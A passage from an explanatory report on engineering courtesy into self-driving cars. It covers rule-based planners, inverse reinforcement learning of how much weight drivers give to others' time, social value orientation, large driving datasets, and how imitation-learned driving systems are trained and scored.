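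### What written rules do well, and where they run out

The great advantage of written rules is that people can check them before anything goes wrong. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that when one car follows another, they do not collide if they obey the RSS following rule. The proof also applies to the code generated from the model, but it holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *b*<sub>hard</sub>.

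Road testing is a poor substitute for this kind of proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause no more than one death in a billion hours, and would have to start again after changing the planning software. An engineer can rerun a proof in far less time. If a car blocks a street, an investigator with access to the rules can also find out which rule kept it there.

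Written rules also give companies something specific to agree on. In 2018, after people in Chandler, Arizona, complained about Waymos hesitating at left turns, the blogger Brad Templeton suggested in *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* that all the designers could meet in one room and work out what the cars should do. He reasoned that there would never be more than a few dozen driving systems. They would have to trade the annoyance a timid car causes the people behind it against the greater risk of an accident with a bolder one. If every company wrote its merging rule as a formula, they could at least compare their values for *b*<sub>gentle</sub>.

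But Salem and colleagues accept that developers can never fully define in advance the conditions a car will meet. Engineers could write rules for the Highway Patrol's moving roadblock, a railway gate that keeps opening and closing, and a family that waves a car on. Each new rule would have to fit with the old ones, and other unusual situations would keep arising.

Some courtesies are also hard to write as rules, and a longer list would not solve that problem. A zipper merge is easy to write down because cars from two lanes take turns. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* wrote it as a formal rule and found that only about 1% of vehicles in its German recordings broke it. Letting someone in out of turn is much harder to specify. It depends on how long they have been waiting, how many people are behind you, how sharply you would have to brake and whether you have just let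 in somebody else. An engineer could set a threshold for each of these, but a driver weighs them together, and a long wait can make up for a small gap. A cost term can express this trade-off, though somebody still has to find the weights.

### Combining rules with learned planners

Much recent work tries to use written rules where they work well and learning for the rest. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) explains that rule-based planners are easy to interpret but hard to extend to complex situations, while learned ones are flexible but don't explicitly follow traffic rules. Developers often check a learned planner's paths afterwards and discard those that break a rule. According to *TrafficSignBench*, this adds computation, and violations are harder to catch in conditions unlike the planner's training data. RSS can serve as such a check because its definitions don't depend on how the planner works.

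Other systems apply the rules earlier. In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues describe one by Han and colleagues that looks up the traffic rules for the scene in front of the car and removes any manoeuvre they forbid. In a no-passing zone, it switches off lane changes for overtaking. In a system by Cai and colleagues, a program retrieves the relevant laws and a language model interprets them for the planner. This saves engineers from writing every rule by hand, but it would do little for courtesy, because a database of laws doesn't include unwritten norms.

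Engineers can also use learning to tune the rules. Censi and colleagues proposed learning values such as the clearance to leave around an obstacle from local traffic, while keeping the safety rules at the top of the ranking so that bad data could not override them. Chang and colleagues' program learns the ranking itself. It keeps the safety-critical group of rules first and reorders the other groups to match people's choices as closely as possible. They caution that learning preferences accurately from data is still difficult.

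This last arrangement seems the most promising for courtesy, because a car could learn local manners and still be open to inspection. A check that only rejects paths can prevent rude or dangerous driving, but it can't make a car considerate, because it can't add a courteous move, such as creeping forward at a merge, that the learned planner never proposed.

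## Courtesy inferred from recordings of human traffic

Engineers who add other people's delay to a cost function still have to decide how much weight to give it. They can pick a number, or they can infer one from how human drivers trade their own time against other people's. A driver who gives up two seconds to save a stranger eight has in effect given the stranger's time at least a quarter as much weight as their own, and enough recorded choices of this kind should reveal the weight drivers usually give. Inverse reinforcement learning is the main method for inferring it, and a planner can then use the resulting cost function to choose the car's path.

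### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Engineers start with demonstrations, which here are vehicles' positions and speeds, recorded several times a second. They then list features, the quantities that drivers might care about. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) used the gap between a car's speed and the speed limit, the smoothness of its acceleration and steering, its distance from the lane the driver wants, and its closeness to surrounding cars. A path's penalty is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight that is not yet known.

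To find the weights, the engineers assume that drivers usually choose a path with a low cost, though not always the lowest. They commonly treat the probability of a path as proportional to e<sup>−cost</sup>. A computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded paths most likely.

Suppose ten drivers in the open lane of the narrowed street each meet a taxi that wants to merge. Letting it in costs the driver 2 seconds. Closing the gap costs the driver nothing and the taxi 8 seconds. If a second of the driver's own time counts as 1 and a second of the taxi's counts as *w*, letting the taxi in costs 2 and closing the gap costs 8*w*, so

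chance of letting the taxi in = e<sup>−2</sup> ÷ (e<sup>−2</sup> + e<sup>−8*w*</sup>)

If the drivers gave no weight to the taxi's time (*w* = 0), each would have a 12% chance of letting it in. Suppose seven of the ten let it in. The best-fitting weight is then about 0.36, which makes that chance 70%. The ten recorded choices are nearly 10,000 times as likely with that weight as with zero. These drivers behaved as if a second of the taxi's time were worth about a third of a second of their own.

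The formula needs a total over the countless paths a driver could take. Sun and colleagues avoid computing it in full by approximating the costs of paths close to each recorded one, assuming the driver picked the best of those. The method therefore treats a driver who braked late by mistake as one who wanted to brake late.

The search can only weigh features the engineers have listed. Many drivers let one car in and then refuse the next, because they have done their share. If "has just let someone in" isn't a listed feature, the program will attribute the refusal to something else, such as a dislike of slowing down. The search also needs varied situations. The example fixed the value of the driver's own time at 1, but if the program had to find both weights, infinitely many pairs of values would fit those ten choices equally well.

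Drivers also differ from one another. Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, recorded four people in a driving simulator and estimated how much acceleration each tolerated and how much distance each kept. The values varied, and one of the four was a trained test driver who liked to use the car's full capabilities. This variation was useful to Menner and colleagues because they wanted to match an automated car to its own passenger's style. A robotaxi company, however, has to choose one style, or a few, for everybody on the street.

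### Cars that plan around their effect on people

Older planners predict where other vehicles will go and then keep out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that this makes cars defensive and hard to read, because it ignores that other drivers respond to them. Their planner predicted those responses using a cost function inferred from human driving.

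For each path the car might take, the program calculates the human driver's best response. It scores each pair using the car's own cost function, picks the best one, has the car take the first step and then recalculates. This assumes that the human reacts to the car but never tries to influence it. In the doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) justifies this simplification by arguing that the full two-player game takes too long to compute and that people don't solve such games in everyday life anyway. Sadigh accepts that the method would work badly against an adversary.

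The planner produced human-like manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first. In a later version, described in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inches forward at a junction to find out whether it can go. The video studies found that human drivers creep forward for the same reason.

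The same calculation can make a car pushy. If the taxi at the merge predicts that the hatchback's driver will brake, its planner assigns almost no penalty to cutting in, because the braking slows only the other driver. Better predictions let the taxi take more advantage of other drivers. Sun and colleagues, including Anca Dragan, a roboticist who also worked on the 2016 planner, noticed that cars planned this way were starting to cut people off and inch forward at junctions to go first. A selfish cost function had done little harm while cars were too cautious to act on it, but its omissions began to matter once the planner could exploit other people's reactions.

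A pushy car also depends on accurate predictions. The human model in Sadigh's thesis came from one person driving among cars that followed preset routes. A driver who is looking at a phone will not brake as that model predicts, and Sadigh warns that robots can easily endanger people by relying on inaccurate models. Sadigh's later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. It probably is more efficient, but it can be called safer only around people who resemble the model.

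### Charging the car for inconvenience

Sun and colleagues' remedy was to make the car pay for the trouble it causes:

total cost = own cost + λ × courtesy cost

courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost under the car's plan − other driver's cost in the best alternative)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how strongly courtesy affects the car's choices. The car gets a penalty for leaving someone worse off than in the alternative, but no reward for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues base this on the psychological finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains. They also considered adding the other driver's whole cost, but that would penalize the car for delays it had not caused and might make it too cautious.

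Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi has three ways to merge and the hatchback's driver would have a cost of 1 if left undisturbed.

| Taxi's plan | Taxi's own cost | Hatchback's cost | Courtesy cost | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 1 | 6 | 5 | **1** | 6 | 16 |
| Merge with a larger gap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | **4** | 6 |
| Wait and merge behind | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

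The selfish taxi cuts in. With λ at 1 it leaves a larger gap, and with λ at 3 it lets the hatchback pass. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, too, the car left more room as λ rose, and the human braked less. When the human was driving a little faster, a courteous car merged behind the human. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, the selfish car turned at once and made the human brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the junction.

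The result depends on what counts as the best alternative, and Sun and colleagues consider three:

- The car is not on the road at all.
- The car does everything it can to help the other driver.
- The car carries on as it was, for example at a steady speed.

In the lane changes, all three comparisons give the same result because the human only wants to keep going. The results differ when the human wants something from the car. In one simulation, a human driver is waiting to turn right onto a road where the automated car is approaching. Making the human wait is an imposition compared with an absent or a helpful car, so the automated car slows down and lets them out. If the comparison is with a car that carries on, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the automated car goes first with a courtesy cost of zero.

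An engineer who chooses the carry-on standard therefore builds in right of way and leaves out the most familiar courtesy on the road, which is giving it up. By that standard, a driver in the open lane who never lets the taxi in is not being inconsiderate, however long the taxi has been waiting.

The term also accounts for only one person. In another simulation, an obstacle blocks the automated car's lane, a human driver is coming the other way and a third car is behind the automated one. With a high enough λ, the automated car first backs up to block the third car, so that the human can pass undisturbed. This would infuriate the third car's driver. Sun and colleagues say that this maneuver may not be practical on real roads and that being courteous to many people at once remains an unsolved problem. At the narrowed street, a taxi that accounted only for the hatchback's driver would wait and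 hold up the six cars behind it.

### The test on Interstate 80

Sun and colleagues then tested whether human drivers behave as if they had such a term. They took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, filmed by cameras on tall buildings for NGSIM, a US government collection of traffic recordings. They ran inverse reinforcement learning on 100 of the lane changes, once with the courtesy term and once without it, and used each resulting cost function to reproduce the other 53.

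With the courtesy term, the simulated paths came closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues call the improvement significant and plot it, but they don't state its size. Testing on separate lane changes was important because adding a term almost always improves the fit to the training data.

This is decent evidence that drivers take account of the car behind, but weaker evidence that they do so out of kindness, because merging smoothly also protects them from being hit. The ordinary safety feature measured only how close other cars were, not how quickly they were approaching, so the courtesy term may have picked up some of this self-interest.

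The inferred weights are also an uncertain guide to what drivers value. When Sun and colleagues added the courtesy term, the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell to about a hundredth of its former value relative to the weight on reaching the new lane, and the weight on smooth acceleration rose more than a hundredfold. The cost functions with and without the term describe the same 100 lane changes.

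### Social value orientation

A single weight for all drivers also hides the differences between them. The 0.36 in the earlier example fits ten drivers who each let the taxi in 70% of the time, but it fits equally well if seven always do and three never do. Knowing which kind of driver is beside it would help the taxi predict whether that driver will let it in.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology for this. Social value orientation is an angle, φ, that states how much weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own:

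utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

At 0 degrees a driver cares only about their own outcome, and at 90 degrees only about the other person's. At 45 degrees the driver weighs both outcomes equally, which psychologists call prosocial. A driver at −45 degrees is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

For the driver who meets the merging taxi, with each second lost as a reward of −1, the sums are:

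| Driver's choice | Own reward | Taxi's reward | Utility at 0° | Utility at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the taxi in | −2 | 0 | −2 | **−1.4** |
| Close the gap | 0 | −8 | **0** | −5.7 |

The selfish driver closes the gap and the prosocial one lets the taxi in. Drivers switch from closing the gap to giving way at an angle of about 14 degrees, so even a mildly considerate person would give way when the taxi has this much more to lose. The weight of 0.36 from the earlier example corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees.

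The car estimates a driver's angle from their movements. The program takes a range of possible angles and predicts the path that a driver with each angle would follow. At the merge, a driver at 0 degrees would hold their speed and a driver at 45 degrees would start to fall back. The program compares these predictions with what the driver has just done, and the closest match gives the most likely angle. It then uses that angle to predict the next few seconds and plan the car's path. When planning, it looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. The rewards come from inverse reinforcement learning on NGSIM recordings.

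The estimate is reliable only when the two cars affect each other's driving. In a simulated merge, Schwarting and colleagues gave the other driver an angle of 80 degrees, which is almost pure altruism. The program's estimate was vague at first, approached the true value as the automated car neared the end of its lane, and drifted away again after the merge. So a taxi can't identify kind drivers from far back in the queue, because a driver with nobody to let in looks much the same whether kind or not.

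Schwarting and colleagues also tested how well the method predicted drivers' paths in 92 real merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101.

| How the program predicted other drivers | Squared error in position (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, and all are selfish | 0.947 |
| Drivers respond to each other, with one fixed angle each | 0.821 |
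| Drivers respond to each other, with angles that change during the merge | 0.753 |

The headline 25% fall in prediction error compares the last line with the first. The fall is about 20% when the baseline is selfish drivers who respond to each other, so most of the gain comes from the angle. Both figures are for squared error. The 25% fall is equivalent to a fall of about 13% in ordinary distance, which would turn an error of 2 metres into one of roughly 1.7.

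The angle can shift back and forth within a single merge, faster than a driver's values would change, so it should not be treated as a measure of character. In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane left no room at first, and the estimate was selfish. A few seconds later the driver dropped back, and the estimate became more prosocial. Once the other car was in, the driver closed the gap, and the estimate became selfish again. Perhaps this driver noticed the other car late, or saw that it was coming in regardless.

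Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But a driver whose lane is ending has to take space from someone, and would look competitive whatever their personality.

The designers must also choose an angle for the car itself. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that it could vary with the situation, becoming more competitive at merges, or that a user could set it. If users set it, a passenger who is late for a flight could make the car less considerate of other road users.

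*Learn2Drive* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) later built the formula into a cruise control in which a neural network sets the acceleration. The angle balances the car's own energy use against steady driving by the person behind. Shifting the balance from the car to the traffic as a whole raised the average speed of the affected vehicles by at least 38%. This result is purely numerical, with equations representing the human drivers. Liu and colleagues also cite research showing that attackers could exploit a controller's prosocial tendencies, much as Riley Rojas exploits a Waymo's caution at a stop sign.

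*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) deals with a narrower problem, junctions where it is unclear who should yield. It describes a car that adjusts to the other driver, built using data on how human drivers respond to each other at such junctions. In a virtual-reality simulator, people had better experiences with this car than with one that always yielded or one that never did. The test shows that people like a car to respond to them, but those two alternatives were easy to beat, and a well-chosen written rule might have done equally well.

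### What larger recordings show

The Interstate 80 and US 101 recordings date from the mid-2000s and cover short stretches of busy motorway. They contain no four-way stops, double-parked vans or robotaxis. Researchers now have much larger collections of data from ordinary cars fitted with instruments and from the sensor logs of self-driving cars.

For a study called SHRP 2, researchers put cameras, radar and GPS in the cars of about 3,500 volunteers in six parts of the United States between 2010 and 2013. Beale and Ali (2025), in *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, processed all 5.4 million trips, which covered more than 34 million miles. By "normative" they mean typical, so in Bicchieri's terms their results describe empirical expectations. A developer who took "normative" to mean how people should drive could teach a car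 to speed.

On roads with a 65 mph limit, drivers aged 16 to 19 covered about 77% of their miles at up to 15 mph over the limit, with little difference between men and women. When there was a car ahead, these young drivers were less than one second behind it for 25% of their miles, compared with 11% for drivers aged 65 to 69. Even the older group drove 46% of its miles less than two seconds behind the car ahead, whereas the RSS settings in the earlier worked example would require about 2.6 seconds at 65 mph.

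These summaries contain almost nothing about courtesy because Beale and Ali added up miles at each speed, distance and lane position, which removes the individual encounters. A driver who slowed to let someone in appears only as a few hundred metres at a lower speed. The original recordings include video from inside and outside the car, so researchers could in principle look for such moments there.

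Self-driving cars record encounters in more detail, because their sensors track everyone around them. Waymo has released much of this material to researchers as the Waymo Open Dataset. *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, by Wen, Jian and He, reports that the larger part of the dataset contains 574 hours of American driving in 103,354 clips, each with a detailed map and the position and speed of every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. It covers city streets, where most discourtesy happens.

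The older data is still useful because each Waymo clip lasts only 20 seconds, too short to capture a 40-second wait at a merge. So Wen and colleagues went back to the Interstate 80 recordings to check their method. Every scene in the Waymo data also includes a Waymo car, and people may drive differently around one.

Wen and colleagues set out to measure that difference by comparing 264 cases in which a human driver followed a Waymo along a straight stretch of highway with 1,376 in which one followed another human. They sorted the drivers into calmer and more aggressive groups, then inferred their preferences using a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which a neural network replaces hand-picked weights. At 43 to 58 km/h, the calmer drivers seemed to prefer following 22 to 28 m behind a Waymo, but only 14 to 20 m behind a human. Aggressive drivers also preferred to leave a Waymo more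 room at similar speeds.

The raw averages show a smaller effect. Calmer drivers stayed 21.7 m behind Waymos and 18.2 m behind humans, but they were driving faster behind the Waymos, so the time gaps were almost the same, at 2.75 and 2.69 seconds. Aggressive drivers stayed 2.24 seconds behind Waymos and 1.98 seconds behind humans. Wen and colleagues also classified the drivers behind Waymos separately from those behind humans. Among the drivers they kept, they classified 56% of those behind Waymos as aggressive, compared with 29% of those behind humans, so "calmer" may not mean the same thing in both groups. People probably give Waymos a little more room, but the 8 m difference in inferred preference probably overstates how much.

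This seems at odds with the finding of Alhuraish and colleagues that drivers cut in about 2 m closer in front of a Waymo than in front of a human driver. Both findings may arise because people expect a Waymo to brake readily, which would make them more comfortable pulling in front of one but more wary when behind it. Neither study can confirm this, because neither includes the drivers' own accounts.

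### Why a recording is not a norm

Anything engineers infer from traffic has the same limitation, because recordings show drivers' actions without their reasons. If the hatchback beside the taxi slows by 5 km/h and a space opens, its driver may have seen the taxi and decided to be kind. The driver may also have been reading a message and slowed without noticing, or braked in fright because the taxi edged over the line. The recorded path can be identical in all three cases, and inverse reinforcement learning would then give the driver the same credit for courtesy.

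The difference matters to the taxi within a second or two. A kind driver will hold the space open, but a distracted one may look up and close it, or fail to react when the taxi moves over. A frightened one may stop suddenly with other cars close behind. A planner that has labelled all three prosocial will predict that each of them will hold the space open.

It could also mislead the engineers over time. If a fleet of pushy cars makes people brake, its sensors will record many drivers giving way. Engineers who retrain the system on those recordings may conclude that people are generous, and the cars will then expect more room than before.

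Better recordings would remove some of this ambiguity. A camera inside the car can show whether the driver was looking at the road, and a driver who slows before the taxi has moved is unlikely to be reacting out of fear. But even a perfect account of drivers' motives would only explain what they did. Many people who close the gap on a merging car would agree, if asked, that they ought to have let it in. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues define good driving by this judgement of what drivers ought to do, which the recordings don't capture.

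Sadigh's thesis describes a program that shows people two possible paths and asks which they prefer, or which is safer. After each answer, it discards the weights that fit badly and designs the next pair to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. In simulation, this found the weights faster than choosing pairs at random. The answers are at least judgements, but they depend on where people imagine themselves sitting. A passenger in the taxi, the driver of the hatchback and somebody six cars back would choose different merges.

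Sun and colleagues accept that inverse reinforcement learning can produce good models of human drivers, but they question whether a car should optimise the inferred weights. They suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than people are, especially when nobody is on board. An empty taxi can give way to other drivers without delaying a passenger.

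## Systems trained to copy human drivers, and how they are tested

Imitation learning doesn't infer a cost function, so nobody has to list the features that drivers care about. A neural network that copies human drivers can pick up courtesies that no engineer thought of, along with the drivers' rudeness. It can also hesitate where no human did.

### Learning by example

Each training example pairs a situation with the human driver's next action. The situation may be recorded as a list of nearby vehicles and their speeds or as raw camera images, and the action as movements of the wheel and pedals or as the path the driver followed over the next few seconds. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a network on San Francisco driving to choose among 217 combinations of steering and acceleration.

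Such a network gives every action a probability, and training raises the probability of the one the human took. A common measure of the error, called the loss, is

loss = −log(probability of the human's action)

If a driver braked gently and the network gave that action a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3. If training raises the chance to 70%, the loss falls to 0.36. The formula ignores how the network spreads the other 30%, so braking slightly too hard and driving into the hatchback count as equally wrong.

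Small errors build up once the network drives a car. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings contain few examples of a car returning to the middle after drifting. If the taxi drifts 20 cm to the left, its position is a little less common in the recordings, so the network's next action is a little less reliable and the taxi may drift further. At a merge, the error can be in timing. If the taxi starts half a second late, the hatchback is closer than it was in any recording.

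Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of taking the car into a situation the recordings don't cover, from which it can't recover. In a 10-second drive, the car spends an average of half a second in unfamiliar situations. In a 40-second drive, it spends an average of about 7 seconds in them, which is 14 times as long.

At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that simply copying human drivers was inadequate, even with 30 million examples. They altered recorded drives to create collisions and departures from the road, penalized both, and added an incentive to make progress. The resulting network could drive a real car.

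### The average of going and yielding

Suppose the taxi and the hatchback are level as they approach the merge. In ten recordings of this situation, five drivers speed up and go first, covering 30 metres in five seconds. The other five ease off and cover 10 metres, which is also fine.

If a network must output a single distance and is trained to minimise squared error, its best output is 20 metres, which gives a squared error of 100 every time. An output of 30 metres would give a squared error of 0 half the time and 400 the other half, or 200 on average. But the hatchback travels about 20 metres in five seconds at 15 km/h, so the taxi stays right beside it. None of the ten drivers did that, and the hatchback's driver has to guess what the taxi will do.

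Many current systems avoid this by proposing several paths. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that proposes 32 at a time. Training adjusts only the proposal closest to the target path, so one proposal can learn to go while another learns to yield. A second part of the network then picks one. But it picks again ten times a second, so if going and yielding score almost the same, slight changes in the hatchback's speed could flip the choice back and forth.

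Driving models still sometimes choose a path between two sensible options. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) show an example from *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo collection of difficult driving situations. People had rated paths that stayed in the lane and paths that changed lanes, but the model being tested drove fast between the two.

### Why closeness to a recording is a poor score

The easiest way to test a copying system is to measure how far its path lies from the human's. Suppose the recorded driver at a merge went first and covered 30 metres. A taxi that yields covers 10 metres and ends up 20 metres off. A taxi that hesitates beside the other car covers 20 metres and ends up only 10 metres off, so it scores better despite being less courteous.

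Xu and colleagues found that this distance was only mildly related to a score based on human ratings, across 19 entries to a public leaderboard. One entry, WayNet, was among the closest to the recordings but had a lower rating score than most. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, reports that longer imitation training gave the closest match to the recordings of any variant in its group, but added the most at-fault failures when the software drove for itself.

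Software drives for itself in a closed-loop test, where the car's actions change what happens next. These tests differ in whether anyone else reacts.

| Test | Does the car go where its software sends it? | Do other drivers react? | What happens if the taxi waits too long at the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a recording | No | No | Its path is some metres from the human's |
| Closed loop with replayed traffic | Yes | No | A car behind may drive into it |
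| Closed loop with reacting traffic | Yes | Yes | Drivers behind brake, queue or go round |

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replayed traffic to stepping into a video in which the other cars are "completely indifferent to your actions". Replays are still common in research because the recorded movements are at least human, but they produce odd crashes. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of their best system, and in 15 of them a replayed road user ran into the software-driven car because it was no longer where the recorded car had been. In *Lao Siji*, making the software stop where the human had stopped, and for as long, brought no clear improvement. If the car then set off late, the replayed car behind hit it.

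Replayed traffic is nearly useless for testing courtesy, because the other drivers never brake, wait or give up a gap in response to the car being tested. Simulated drivers that react can do all of this, but the test is only as accurate as the model of how real drivers react.

### Whose driving to copy

Some drivers in the recordings used for training drive badly. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) shows one in Singapore driving the wrong way in the opposite lane, and one in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light. A network trained to copy them would get a higher loss for driving better than they did. Engineers can search for violations like these and remove them, but a driver who closes the gap on a merging taxi is harder to filter out because the recording looks like ordinary car-following.

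Engineers can instead train a system to copy what people do when they correct the software. Ren and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University and the Chinese carmaker Changan, used 11,162 cases in which a driver in Chongqing, Beijing or Shanghai took over from a self-driving system. About a third of the raw cases concerned lane changes. These corrections are also imperfect examples. Drivers often take over too late, and a network that copies them learns to react late. Drivers also sometimes take over when the software is doing fine.

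The researchers therefore made alternatives to each recorded path. They moved the human's correction forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and added random variations of the paths the software had proposed. They trained a second network to score all of these paths, using normal driving as good examples and the seconds before a takeover as bad ones. An alternative replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored clearly higher. This changed about a third of the examples in that window.

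They tested the results in 587 scenes reconstructed from takeovers that they had kept out of training. The figures are percentages of scenes the car got through successfully.

| Situation | Original software | After copying the corrections | After copying the rescored paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9 | 84.9 | 92.7 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 42.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 |
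| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8 | 38.8 | 51.0 |
| All scenes, including other types | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

Simply copying the corrections helped a lot with left turns but made the car slightly worse when somebody cut in, which fits the idea that a car trained on late corrections learns to react late. Replacing the human's path whenever an alternative scored even slightly higher also did less well overall (about 79%), so the human examples were worth keeping in most cases.

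However, the gains are in avoiding crashes. A run counted as a success if the software produced a valid path and hit nothing, so a car could have passed even if it blocked a simulated street for the whole scene. The other traffic was a replay of recorded driving and did not react to the car.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

In reinforcement learning, software practises in a simulator and gets a reward or a penalty for the outcome, so it can learn to recover from situations that no recorded driver got into. Lu and colleagues combined it with imitation:

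training goal = expected reward + weight × closeness to the human's actions

Where there are plenty of recordings of human driving, both imitation and the reward guide the car. In unfamiliar situations, it relies mainly on the reward. The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and replayed the other traffic as recorded. They counted a collision or a departure from the road as a failure, and measured progress as the distance the car covered along the route, as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered.

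| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Copying while driving in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Copying plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than the better of the two copying methods. Over all scenes, it did slightly worse than that method and drove a noticeably shorter distance.

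The reward probably explains why the car made less progress. It only takes off points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, so a car standing still in the middle of its lane loses none until another vehicle gets too close. Only the imitation term encourages it to move. When the researchers added a small reward for progress, the car got much further with little loss of safety, but a large one made its driving worse.

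Trained with the reward alone, the car swerved more, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the human's distance. Lu and colleagues warn that such a car may be technically safe but struggle to make progress when it has to coordinate with people. A penalty for delaying others would always be zero in replayed traffic, because the other drivers never slow down for the car.

More recent systems use richer simulators. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving competition, first copies recorded driving and then practises in AlpaSim, a simulator from the chip company Nvidia. An attempt ends as soon as the car crashes or leaves the road. *DriveZero* (2026) uses no human paths. Its camera-based system learns from a teacher program trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher beat the recorded human driver in all six closed-loop settings of a test called nuPlan.

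The camera-based system also outscored the human driver on another test, NAVSIM. According to Xu and colleagues, the NAVSIM score heavily weights the car's progress, its comfort and the time left before a possible collision. Letting another driver in slows the car's progress and earns no points, so a car could outscore a human partly by letting fewer drivers in.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that reinforcement learning is most useful as a complement to imitation. *DriveZero* suggests that software can now learn safe and efficient driving without human examples. But the survey's view still seems right for courtesy, because nobody has yet written a reward that covers it, and recordings of human drivers include examples of them letting each other in.

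Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards based on what its automated Critic detects. The criteria Waymo lists are safety, obedience to traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking. The last two mostly matter to the passenger. The company also says it uses feedback from riders and communities to find driving that needs improvement, which could include the views of people stuck behind the car.

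### Paths that people have rated

Human raters can judge a path that no recorded driver took. The collection by Xu and colleagues contains 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. Raters found the moment in a clip when a decision was needed, picked three possible paths for the next five seconds, at least one of which had to be good, and scored each path out of 10.

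Every path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or for inefficiency, which includes hesitation. They could deduct more if a path had several faults. A path whose only fault was hesitation still scored 9 out of 10.

A model's path then gets the score of the rated path it matches best, with a reduction if the match is poor and a minimum of 4. Teams can use this score as a reward in reinforcement learning. One entry, Poutine, did so and reached 7.99. AutoVLA, which used closeness to the recording as its reward, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning to the better reward. The reward's effect is hard to isolate, because the two entries also used different training data, and a third entry reached 7.74 without reinforcement learning.

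The scoring is too coarse for some courtesies. When a rated path starts almost at a standstill, a model's path gets full credit if it is within 2 metres of it along the road after three seconds and within 3.6 metres after five. At a four-way stop, creeping forward half a metre would therefore score the same as standing still, although other drivers would think the car was claiming the right to go next.

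The raters also judged each path against the recorded movements of everyone else, so they had to imagine how people would have responded.

### Written reasons attached to examples

Recordings don't show why drivers acted as they did. *DriveFoundry* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi's electric-vehicle business, adds reasons to the training examples. For each scene, a vision-language model (a program that handles both images and text) and human experts identify the facts that matter. They also compare several possible paths and consider how the decision would change if the facts were different. At the merge, they might note that the taxi should go because the hatchback is slowing to make room, but should wait if the hatchback is slowing for a pedestrian.

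The paper also divides the loss from a bad decision into two parts:

loss = (best possible path − best path proposed) + (best path proposed − path chosen)

Each term is the value of a path. Suppose that creeping forward and then taking the gap is worth 10, but the taxi compares only cutting in at once (worth 6) and waiting (worth 4). If it waits, it loses 6 points, 4 because creeping was not among its options and 2 because it chose the worse of the two it had. More examples of creeping would help with the first part of the loss, and better comparisons between paths would help with the second.

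In AlpaSim, Xiaomi tested a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It had fewer close encounters and left the road less often than Alpamayo 2 Super, an Nvidia model almost four times its size, but it also made less progress and got a lower overall score. A car that was simply more cautious would produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that the model learned when to go from the written reasons. In a separate comparison, training a much smaller model on perception, reasons, actions and outcomes together cut its path error over five seconds by about 54%, but this error also measures only how closely the model matches a recorded drive.

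### Copying the cars nearby

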